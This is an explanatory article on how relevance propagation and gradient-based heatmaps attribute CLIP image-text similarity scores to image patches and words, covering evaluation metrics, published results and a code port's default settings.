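# Relevance propagation and head-wise decomposition of CLIP image-text scores

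## How CLIP scores an image against a text, and what a heatmap of the score asserts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a family of neural networks that score how well an image matches a text. Researchers have built image classifiers, segmentation tools and image generators on top of it. The score is a single number and doesn't show which parts of the image contributed to it. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach may score highly against "a photo of a dog" because of the dog, the sand or the leash.

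Relevance propagation and head-wise decomposition both trace a CLIP score back to parts of the image. Relevance propagation combines the network's attention weights with gradients, layer by layer. Head-wise decomposition writes the network's representation of the image as a sum and measures how much each term adds to the score. Both methods usually produce a heatmap laid over the image, and both depend on how the network computes the score.

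### The two encoders

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, its embedding. The text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. If $v$ is the image embedding and $t$ the text embedding, the CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two:

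$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths do not affect it.

During training the model receives a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, which allow $N^2$ pairings of an image with a text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768. Training multiplies the cosines of all the pairings by a learned scale factor, the temperature, and then raises the cosines of the $N$ real pairs and lowers those of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The training signal therefore contains no information about where objects are. Any visual pattern that helps separate the right caption from the 32,767 wrong ones is useful, including backgrounds.

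Most tests of CLIP heatmaps use zero-shot classification, sorting images into classes without training on examples of those classes. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the texts, and picks the class whose text has the highest CLIP score with the image. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard supervised classifier, on the ImageNet photographs without using any of the 1.28 million examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

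### From patches to an image embedding

CLIP's image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the methods discussed here were designed for transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into equal squares called patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, starts from the same learned vector for every image. CLIP computes the image embedding from the final state of the class token, so any information about the image in the embedding must have moved from the patch tokens into the class token.

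Model names give the size and the patch width, so ViT-B/16 is the Base model with 16-pixel patches. Base has 12 layers, token vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads per layer. Large (ViT-L) has 24 layers and Huge (ViT-H) has 32, both with 16 heads per layer.

Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block. Attention moves information between tokens. Three linear maps produce a query, a key and a value vector from every token. To update the class token, the layer takes the dot product of the class token's query with the key of each token $i$, divides by the square root of the key's dimension, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive attention weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. The layer then adds up the values, weighted by $\alpha_i$, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel,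 each with its own attention weights and value vectors.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that a head's work splits into two separable questions: which tokens information comes from, and what information moves. The attention weights settle the first. The value and output matrices settle the second, and for each head $h$ their product is a single matrix $W_h$. Within one layer, what head $h$ moves from token $i$ into the class token is then

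$$m_{h,i} = \alpha_{h,i}\,(W_h\, u_i)$$

where $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the head's attention weight on token $i$ and $u_i$ is the state of that token as it enters the layer. Adding over all tokens and heads gives the layer's full attention output for the class token. A large attention weight on a patch is thus weak evidence about the score, because the vector that the head moves from there may point in a direction that has nothing to do with the text.

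The MLP block is a two-layer network that processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Layer normalization complicates this simple sum. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. In the vision transformer it acts on the input of every attention and MLP block, and it acts once more on the final class token $z_0^L$. A projection matrix $P$ then maps the result into the space that images and texts share:

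$$v = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^L)$$

The standard deviation depends on the whole vector. Anyone who wants to split $v$ into separate contributions has to decide how to treat it.

The text encoder is also a transformer. Its counterpart to the class token is the end-of-text token, whose final state goes through layer normalization and a linear projection to become the text embedding. Each text token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the end-of-text token, which follows all the words, can draw on the whole text. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a method that explains the image side through the class token can explain the text side through the end-of-text token, giving each word a weight.

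### Gradients and gradient-weighted activation maps

The gradient of the score with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the score changes when that quantity changes slightly. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) takes the gradient of the CLIP score with respect to the input image, drops the sign and reduces the three colour channels to one value per pixel. A high value means that a small change at that pixel would change the score. It doesn't show whether the score would go up or down, or what would happen if the pixel's whole surroundings were removed, since that is a large change.

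The gradient of the cosine score $s$ with respect to the image embedding $v$ is $(\hat t - s\,\hat v)/\|v\|$, where hats mark vectors scaled to length one. This is the text direction $\hat t$ minus its component along the image embedding, divided by the length of $v$. The component is subtracted because moving $v$ along its own direction changes only its length, which does not affect the cosine.

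Pixel gradients tend to be noisy, and the more common baseline uses internal features. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the gradient-weighted activation map for convolutional networks, whose layers produce a grid of features. It averages the gradient of the score over all grid positions to get one weight per feature channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels at each position and sets negative sums to zero, leaving only positions that count in favour of the class.

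In a transformer the patch tokens take the place of the grid. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, give the adapted formula. For tokens $z_i^l$ with $d$ channels after layer $l$, and $n$ patches,

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_{i,k}^l}, \qquad \mathrm{map}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k\, z_{i,k}^l\right)$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Index 0 is the class token, which goes into the average but not into the map. The values for the patches, rescaled and enlarged to the size of the image, form the heatmap.

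All positions share the weight $w_k$. Sharing the weight is exact for convolutional networks whose classifier averages the features over the grid, because every position then has the same gradient. A vision transformer gives each patch its own attention weight in each head, so the shared weight is an approximation there, possibly a poor one.

The choice of layer matters as well. The natural candidate would be the last one, as in a convolutional network. But CLIP discards the last layer's patch outputs: only the class token goes on to the projection. As *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes for transformer classifiers in general, the gradient with respect to every other token at that point is zero. If the average leaves out the class token, the map is blank. If the average includes it, the weights come from the class token alone and multiply patch vectors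 that never entered the score, so the map may look sensible without recording any influence. (Comparing these patch outputs directly with the text embedding is also a known way to get maps that light up the background, which is one reason researchers went looking for better methods.)

The patch tokens that enter the last layer do affect the score, because they supply keys and values for the class token's attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed their gradient-weighted maps from the layer before the last, while Bousselham and colleagues tried several layers and settled on layer 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16. In practice, "Grad-CAM on CLIP" refers to several baselines, and a comparison against it depends on which one the researchers picked.

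Heatmaps also have a problem that no choice of formula fixes. They place the value for token $i$ over patch $i$, as though the token still described that patch, but attention has been mixing tokens from the whole image since the first layer. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) hypothesizes that in the 32-layer ViT-H, the value vectors are so thoroughly mixed that they no longer isolate the content of their own patch. This should matter more for maps from deeper layers.

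### Faithfulness and localization accuracy

Someone who shows a heatmap of a CLIP score may mean that the bright region affected the score, or that it shows where the object is. Faithfulness is how well the map ranks regions by their influence on the model's output. Localization accuracy is how well the map overlaps the object that a person outlined or marked.

When a model uses context, a heatmap can be faithful to the model without matching the object's location. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers without access to their internals, gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relied partly on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct about the classifier but loses points when compared with a box drawn around the car. CLIP also uses context. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman,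 Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) tests it on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify its water birds when they appear over land, so a faithful map for "waterbird" ought to show some of the water. A map can also trace the bird's outline neatly when the score came from elsewhere, and this error is harder to spot because the map looks convincing.

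Researchers use separate tests for the two properties.

| Test | Property | Procedure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive perturbation | Faithfulness | Mask pixels from most to least relevant; take the area under the accuracy curve | Lower |
| Negative perturbation | Faithfulness | Mask pixels from least to most relevant; take the same area | Higher |
| Deletion | Faithfulness | Remove the most relevant pixels first; record class probability or accuracy | Lower |
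| Insertion | Faithfulness | Start from a blank or blurred image and add the most relevant pixels first | Higher |
| Pixel accuracy | Localization | Threshold the map into object and background; count the share of pixels that match a human outline | Higher |
| mIoU (mean intersection over union) | Localization | Divide the area common to thresholded map and outline by the area they cover together; average | Higher |
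| mAP (mean average precision) | Localization | Combine precision and recall over all thresholds instead of choosing one | Higher |
| Pointing game | Localization | Count how often the map's highest point falls on the object | Higher |

Deletion and positive perturbation are the same test apart from details. Insertion and negative perturbation are also closely related, because adding the top 30% of pixels produces the same image as masking the bottom 70%, provided both use the same filler. The details still differ enough to make numbers from different papers hard to compare. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* measures the area under the curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked. Zhao and colleagues take 100 steps of 0.5% each, which covers only the first half of the pixels, and subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number.

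The filler itself can affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that pasting an oval region onto a plain grey canvas can lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. They kept constant values for deletion because a good classifier can often recover small blurred regions from their surroundings.

Perturbation tests also measure faithfulness incompletely. They use only how a map ranks the pixels by relevance. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that a method can wrongly give the background positive relevance without doing worse under positive perturbation, as long as it gives the object more. For CLIP, the tests usually measure classification accuracy rather than the image-text score. A region that raises the score of every class name equally doesn't change the ranking of classes, so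 finding it doesn't improve a map's result.

The localization tests pixel accuracy and mIoU depend on the threshold applied to the map. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* thresholds each map at its mean for pixel accuracy, whereas Bousselham and colleagues rescale the map and threshold it at 0.5. The usual dataset is ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images with outlined objects. Work on CLIP also uses two variants. Point-wise mIoU is for datasets where people marked points instead of outlines, and the energy pointing game measures the share of a map's total brightness that lies inside the object. Zhao and colleagues, who report both kinds of test, state that localization is not a measure of faithfulness.

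### Mean-ablation, direct and indirect effects

Perturbation removes parts of the image. To find out which parts of the network matter, researchers remove components, most often by mean-ablation. They replace a component's output with its average over a dataset and measure how much accuracy falls. The average keeps whatever the component adds to every image, so the drop in accuracy reflects only the information the component provides about individual images.

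A component can affect the score directly and indirectly. Its output to the class token stays in the residual stream until the end, and what that output adds to the final image embedding is the component's direct contribution. Later layers also receive the output as part of their input, and the resulting change in what they add is the component's indirect effect. Suppose a head in layer 5 adds 0.02 to the score directly, and its output causes a head in layer 11 to add 0.05 instead of 0.01. The layer 5 head has a direct contribution of 0.02 and an indirect effect of 0.04. Replacing only its term in the final sum lowers the score by 0.02, while replacing its output inside the network and running the later layers again lowers it by 0.06. Anything a component writes into a patch token affects the score only indirectly, because it reaches the embedding only if a later head moves it to the class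 token.

This arithmetic is too simple for real networks, because later layers can compensate for a loss. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) mean-ablated all the neurons (the single units of an MLP block) in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 in two ways. When they replaced the neurons' activations and let the rest of the network respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they replaced only what these neurons send through later attention heads to the output, and held everything else fixed, accuracy fell to 29.6%. They attribute the larger drop from the narrower intervention to self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for the missing one. (Their paper uses "indirect effect" for the total change under the first kind of intervention, a wider sense than the one given above.) A small drop after an intervention is therefore poor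 evidence that a component contributed nothing.

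## Relevance propagation through attention layers

Attention mixes the patch tokens from the first layer on, so a method that traces a score back to the image has to follow the links between tokens through every layer and estimate how much each link mattered. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) published the procedure that researchers commonly use for this on CLIP, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Later papers call it relevance propagation, GAE, GenAtt, GAME, CheferCAM or HilaCAM. It grew out of two older methods, and most of its rules are easiest to understand as fixes for their problems.

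### Layer-wise relevance propagation and attention rollout

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers that predate transformers. LRP starts at the classifier's output, whose relevance is the output value itself, and works backwards. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to neuron $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, its share of $k$'s relevance $R_k$ is

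$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2. The inputs receive relevance 9 and −3, which still total 6. This property, called conservation, holds at every layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the classifier's output. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

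Conservation alone doesn't make a relevance map meaningful. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that many formulas satisfy, and they give an example of a poor one. Distributing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution conserves relevance, but it gives every input the same sign. The proportional rule is undefined when its denominator is zero and gives huge values when the denominator is close to zero.

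*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to find which attention heads matter. It stopped the backward pass at the layer under study, so it ranked heads but did not produce a map of the input. Later papers use a version of this method as a baseline called partial LRP, which averages the heads of the last attention layer by their relevance.

Attention rollout needs only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$, in which row $j$ lists how strongly token $j$ draws on every token. They add the identity matrix $I$ for what the residual stream keeps of the token itself, and give the two parts equal weight:

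$$\hat A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives the rollout. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a final-layer token, where a path's weight is the product of the matrix entries along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the words of 2,000 test sentences one at a time, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking from attention. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger sentiment model, where they compared against input gradients instead, the correlation for rollout was only slightly higher than for raw attention (0.13 against 0.09). They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

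Attention rollout ignores the model's output, which is its worst flaw for explaining a CLIP score. It would give an image the same map for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of sand", because the calculation doesn't use the text. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* points out that rollout also doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so they add up when they should cancel. In that paper's experiments, rollout often highlighted irrelevant tokens.

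### The CVPR 2021 method

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (CVPR 2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf kept rollout's multiplication across layers but replaced the plain attention weights with LRP relevance and gradients. They first had to solve three problems in applying LRP to transformers.

LRP's usual rule assumes that activations are never negative, but transformers use functions such as GELU that let some negative values through. "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" therefore passes relevance only along connections where activation times weight is not negative. The residual stream causes another problem because it adds vectors whose entries may nearly cancel. If 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, and the sum has relevance 1, the proportional rule assigns them relevances of 1,000 and −999. The total is correct, but individual values can become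 very large. Attention causes a third problem because it multiplies two computed matrices, the attention weights and the values, and the relevance that the rule assigns to the two doesn't add up to the original amount.

They fix the last two problems with a normalization that divides the total relevance between the two operands in proportion to the absolute value of each operand's summed relevance. The 1,000 and −999 become roughly 0.5 each.

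With LRP relevance $R^A$ available for every attention weight, the matrix for each layer is

$$\bar A = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A \odot R^{A})^+\right]$$

Here $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative entries with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The gradient depends on the class, so the map does too.

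An ablation in the same paper tests how much multiplying across layers adds. On a supervised ViT-Base classifier, the full method reached an mIoU of 61.95 on ImageNet-Segmentation and an area under the curve of 17.03 for positive perturbation, where lower is better. Using the last layer alone gave 59.93 and 18.01. A single layer near the input did far worse, at 39.06 and 27.33. The authors conclude that most of their advantage comes from combining relevance with attention gradients. Multiplying across layers improved the result much less.

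The method covers only self-attention, in which all tokens belong to one sequence, and it requires a custom version of every layer in the network. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as more principled than rollout but more dependent on the architecture.

### The ICCV 2021 rules

The successor paper, presented at ICCV later that year, extends the approach to bi-modal transformers, which process image and text together. Some of these models use co-attention, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. CLIP has no co-attention because its encoders' outputs are compared only in the final cosine similarity, so only the self-attention rules below apply to it.

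The method keeps one relevance matrix for each pairing of modalities: $R^{tt}$ for text with text, $R^{ii}$ for image with image, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ for the mixed cases. Each row represents a token in its current state, and each column represents an input token. Before any attention is applied, each token contains only its own information, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start at zero.

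**Averaging the heads.** For each attention layer the method computes

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

where $y$ is the output to explain. The attention weight $A$ has taken the place of the LRP relevance $R^A$. Weight times gradient is a first-order estimate of how much $y$ would fall if someone set that one attention weight to zero and left everything else alone. Heads differ in importance, so a plain average would distort the map. The gradient brings a head's entries close to zero when the output hardly depends on them.

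The method clips negative products to zero before averaging across heads. Suppose two heads link the class token to the same patch, with products of +0.3 and −0.3. To first order their effects cancel, and a plain average would be 0, but clipping first gives 0.15, so the patch looks mildly relevant. If both products were −0.3, the patch would get 0, the same as a patch with no influence. The map therefore can't show which regions lower a score. Chefer and colleagues adopt the clipping from their CVPR method without arguing for it again. One likely benefit is that it prevents two negative entries from producing a positive relevance when later steps multiply entries from different layers.

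Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations give a token's effect the wrong sign. They removed the token with the largest absolute weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the weight implied. On a visual question answering dataset, raw attention failed for 40% of examples and attention times gradient for 6%. The latter figure rose to 25% when they dropped the gradient's sign. Among the methods designed for transformers, relevance propagation did best overall, though it still failed for some examples. The test covers only the top-ranked token, so a map can pass it while leaving out every region that counts against the answer.

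**Updating within a modality.** After each self-attention layer the method applies

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A\,R$$

The first term accounts for the residual stream, which preserves the token's existing information. In the second term, $\bar A$ represents what the token receives from other tokens in this layer, and multiplying by $R$ traces those contributions back to the inputs. The mixed matrices are updated in the same way. For a text layer, the update is $R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A\,R^{ti}$, because a word that receives information from another word also receives any image information the other word had absorbed.

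For a model with self-attention only, $L$ layers of this rule amount to

$$R = (I + \bar A_L)\cdots(I + \bar A_2)(I + \bar A_1)$$

This is the rollout product with gradient-weighted attention instead of averaged attention, and without the factor of one half. It is also the CVPR product with $A$ in place of $R^A$.

**Updating between modalities.** Co-attention needs an extra step. Gradients tend to be small, so the relevance accumulated from other tokens is small next to the ones on the diagonal. The authors want a token's own content and its accumulated context to count equally. They subtract the identity, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add the identity back:

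$$\bar R = \frac{R - I}{\text{row sums of }(R - I)} + I$$

A row of context such as (0, 0.03, 0.01) becomes (0, 0.75, 0.25). When text tokens draw on image tokens, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A\,R^{it}$$

The normalized matrices on both sides of $\bar A$ account for mixing within each modality before the two interacted. The second rule covers text content that had already moved into the image tokens and now returns to the text. When image tokens attend to text, the same rules apply with the roles swapped.

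A classifier makes its decision from the class token, so the explanation is the class token's row of the final relevance matrix. If the class token belongs to the text sequence, its row in $R^{ti}$ gives the relevance of the image tokens and its row in $R^{tt}$ gives the relevance of the words. A vision transformer has only one matrix, and the heatmap is the class token's row without the entry for the class token itself.

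### A two-layer example

Take an image encoder with a class token and two patches. In layer 1, patch 2 draws 0.5 from patch 1, where 0.5 is an entry of $\bar A$ and so already includes the gradient. In layer 2, the class token draws 0.1 from patch 1 and 0.4 from patch 2. All other entries are zero. With rows and columns in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2, the relevance after layer 1 is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

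The last row records that patch 2's token now holds its own content plus 0.5 from patch 1. Layer 2 changes only the class token's row:

$$(1,\,0,\,0) + 0.1\,(0,\,1,\,0) + 0.4\,(0,\,0.5,\,1) = (1,\,0.3,\,0.4)$$

The patches get 0.3 and 0.4. A map from layer 2 alone would give 0.1 and 0.4, leaving out the 0.2 that reaches the class token from patch 1 through patch 2. Without the added term $R$ in the update, the class row would be (0, 0.2, 0) and patch 2 would disappear from the map, because only routes that move from one token to another in every layer would count.

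The example also shows that these values, unlike LRP relevances, aren't shares of the score. The gradient at layer 1 already reflects how the later layers use that link, and the rule then multiplies by layer 2's link again. Doubling the output $y$ doubles every entry of $\bar A$, which doubles the one-step routes and quadruples the two-step ones. In the example, the patches would then get 1.0 and 0.8, so patch 1 would overtake patch 2 even though neither the image nor the network's use of it had changed. Dividing the output by ten gives 0.012 and 0.04, almost the same proportions as layer 2 alone. For CLIP, the gradient of the cosine can therefore produce a different map from the gradient of the cosine multiplied by the temperature.

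Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, criticize the related assumption that a token's earlier content and what it draws through attention should be added without weighting. They replace the update with $R \leftarrow \alpha R + \beta \bar A R$, where each row of $\bar A$ sums to one and $\alpha + \beta = 1$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the token vectors before and after attention, multiplied by their gradients. Their test model uses a trained network on top of frozen CLIP encoders to answer questions and write captions, and the weighted version did better than the original in perturbation tests on both tasks. These tests evaluated explanations of the added network's outputs, not of the CLIP score.

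### Results on question answering, detection and classification

Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on two models that answer questions about images. VisualBERT puts words and image regions into one sequence and uses only self-attention, while LXMERT also uses co-attention. The tests removed image or text tokens, instead of pixels, from 10,000 random examples in the validation set of VQA, a standard question answering dataset. Accuracy never reaches zero, because the models can still guess from the modality that remains. Chefer and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet test from their CVPR paper, using the supervised ViT-Base.

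| Model and what was removed | Test | Relevance propagation | CVPR 2021 method | Raw attention | Partial LRP | Grad-CAM on heads | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | Negative (higher is better) | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 60.90 | 60.08 | 58.64 |
| LXMERT, image | Positive (lower is better) | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 52.82 | 59.21 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, text | Negative | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 45.15 | 37.99 | 32.05 |
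| LXMERT, text | Positive | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 24.22 | 34.14 | 39.29 |
| VisualBERT, image | Negative | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 | 67.42 | 65.89 | 67.44 |
| VisualBERT, image | Positive | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 | 51.22 | 63.00 | 58.41 |
| VisualBERT, text | Negative | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 | 46.51 | 44.31 | 40.93 |
| VisualBERT, text | Positive | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 | 36.85 | 41.45 | 40.77 |
| ViT-Base, image | Negative | 54.61 | 54.16 | 45.55 | 50.49 | 41.52 | 53.10 |
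| ViT-Base, image | Positive | 17.32 | 17.03 | 23.99 | 19.64 | 34.06 | 20.05 |

Relevance propagation beats Grad-CAM and rollout in every row. On ViT-Base, it leads rollout by only 1.5 points on the negative test and 2.7 on the positive one, but it leads Grad-CAM by 13 and nearly 17 points. These ViT-Base figures are for explanations of the class that the model predicted. When the authors explained the correct class instead, relevance propagation improved slightly, to 55.67 on the negative test and 16.72 on the positive one, which they take as a sign that its maps depend on the class.

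The Grad-CAM baseline treats the class token's attention in each head of the last layer as a feature channel, so each head gets one gradient averaged over all patches. Zhao and colleagues and Bousselham and colleagues instead compute maps for CLIP from token features. The CVPR ablation that used only the last layer, with a separate gradient for each patch, scored 18.01 on the positive test, where lower is better, compared with 34.06 for this Grad-CAM. Both methods use the last layer, so layer depth can't explain the gap. The ablation also used LRP relevance, so the gap can't be attributed to the gradients alone, but much of Grad-CAM's deficit probably comes from how the authors adapted it.

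The largest gains were on DETR, a transformer that detects objects and draws boxes around them. Its decoder has one query token for each potential object, and these queries attend to the encoded image through co-attention. Chefer and colleagues took the row of relevance scores for each confident detection, thresholded it into a mask, and compared the masks with human outlines on the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO. Their method had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the CVPR method, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout. For large objects, its average precision was 24.6, compared with 12.4 for the CVPR method.

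This is an easy test of localization accuracy, because the authors lowered the overlap required for a match from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. They report that under a stricter threshold, the baselines were barely better than chance and their own method was two to three times better. The CVPR method was also at a disadvantage, because it has no rules for co-attention and the authors had it use only the last co-attention map. The gap between 7.2 and 13.1 therefore mostly reflects the co-attention rules, which a CLIP encoder never uses.

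Ablations support some of those rules more strongly than others. On DETR, average precision fell to 11.7 without the row normalization, and to 11.5 when the co-attention rule ignored earlier self-attention. On LXMERT's image tokens, the same two changes made results about one point worse on the negative test and half a point better on the positive test. The authors suggest that self-attention matters less there because LXMERT receives only 36 image regions, already filtered for overlap. Dropping the old relevance from every update, as in the (0, 0.2, 0) case above, reduced DETR's average precision to 0.1.

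### Dropping the LRP step

On models with only self-attention, the ICCV and CVPR methods differ only in that the ICCV method uses $A$ when averaging heads and the CVPR method uses $R^A$, which comes from LRP. Comparing them in the VisualBERT and ViT-Base rows of the table therefore directly tests the effect of LRP. The ICCV method is well ahead on VisualBERT's text tokens. Elsewhere the two are within about half a point, with the CVPR method slightly better on both positive tests for images. When the authors added LRP back to the ICCV method on LXMERT, the negative image score fell from 63.24 to 62.41, the positive image score stayed at 51.10, and the text scores moved by less than half a point.

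They conclude that LRP is unnecessary and recommend omitting it, since it needs a custom implementation of every layer, while their own method needs only a few hooks to record attention weights and gradients. On this evidence the recommendation is reasonable for ranking tokens, but it gives up conservation, so the relevance values can no longer be claimed to add up to the output. Some of the same researchers later returned to LRP. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) introduces rules that restore conservation in attention and layer normalization, and *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds relevance for token positions. Work on gradient-weighted propagation has also continued. For instance, *GRAF-VLA* (2026) extends it to models that output actions.

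The ICCV paper tests its method on VisualBERT, LXMERT, DETR and a supervised ViT-Base, but not on CLIP. None of the tested models outputs a cosine similarity between two separately encoded inputs. The introduction cites CLIP as a reason to want explanations of image-text models, but the method's connection with CLIP comes from the authors' code repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists CLIP among the repository's topics.

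## Relevance propagation applied to CLIP's two encoders

CLIP needs only a small part of the ICCV method. It has no co-attention, so the mixed matrices $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ would stay at zero. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) presents the reduced method, in which each encoder has its own relevance matrix, updated with only the self-attention rule. The class token's row of the image matrix gives the heatmap, and the end-of-text token's row of the text matrix gives a relevance for each word.

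The relevance calculations for the two encoders are linked only through the gradient of the score $s$. The image encoder never receives the text, so for a given image its attention weights $A$ are the same for every text, and only $\partial s/\partial A$ changes. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding $v$, $(\hat t - s\,\hat v)/\|v\|$, backpropagated through the encoder. Changing the text can therefore change how much weight each head's attention gets in the relevance calculation, but not which patches the head attends to.

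The text enters this formula as a single finished vector, so the method produces one image map for the whole text. For "a black dog chasing a white cat", the map doesn't show whether "black" is linked to the dog or the cat. Attributing the score to pairs of words and image regions requires other methods. A demo on Hugging Face works around this by running the method separately for each noun phrase in a sentence, but each of those maps explains the phrase's score rather than the sentence's.

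### From an image-text pair to two maps

Chefer and colleagues' code repository includes a notebook for CLIP. Towhee, an open-source library from the company Zilliz, has a port of the code, which works as follows.

1. It crops the image to a square of 224 × 224 pixels, copies it once for each text, and runs CLIP on the batch. From the resulting table of scores it keeps the diagonal, which pairs copy $k$ with text $k$, and adds up those entries. Each entry depends only on its own copy and text, so the gradients of different pairs stay separate.
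2. For each attention layer, it takes the gradient of that sum with respect to the attention weights.
3. It multiplies the gradient by the attention weights, entry by entry.
4. It sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads.
5. It adds the result to the relevance matrix by the self-attention rule.
6. For the image, it returns the class token's row without the class token's own entry. For the text, it takes the end-of-text token's row, drops the markers that open and close the text, and divides the remaining values by their sum.

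The division in the last step makes the word values add up to one, whatever the score. A caption that doesn't fit the image therefore gets as much total relevance as one that does, so word values can only be compared within the same caption.

### The default start layer

The port skips every layer before a chosen start layer, and for both encoders the start layer is 11 by default. The code counts from zero, so in a 12-layer encoder this leaves only the last layer. The relevance matrix is then $I + \bar A_{12}$, and the value for patch $i$ is

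$$r_i = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\alpha_{h,i}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_{h,i}}\right)^{+}\right]$$

where $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ of the last layer gives patch $i$ when it updates the class token. Nothing has been propagated between layers. The map is one layer's attention weighted by its gradient, although users know it by the name of a method that accumulates relevance over the whole network. Towhee's function for drawing the maps doesn't offer a choice of start layer, so anyone who uses it on a 12-layer model gets this version.

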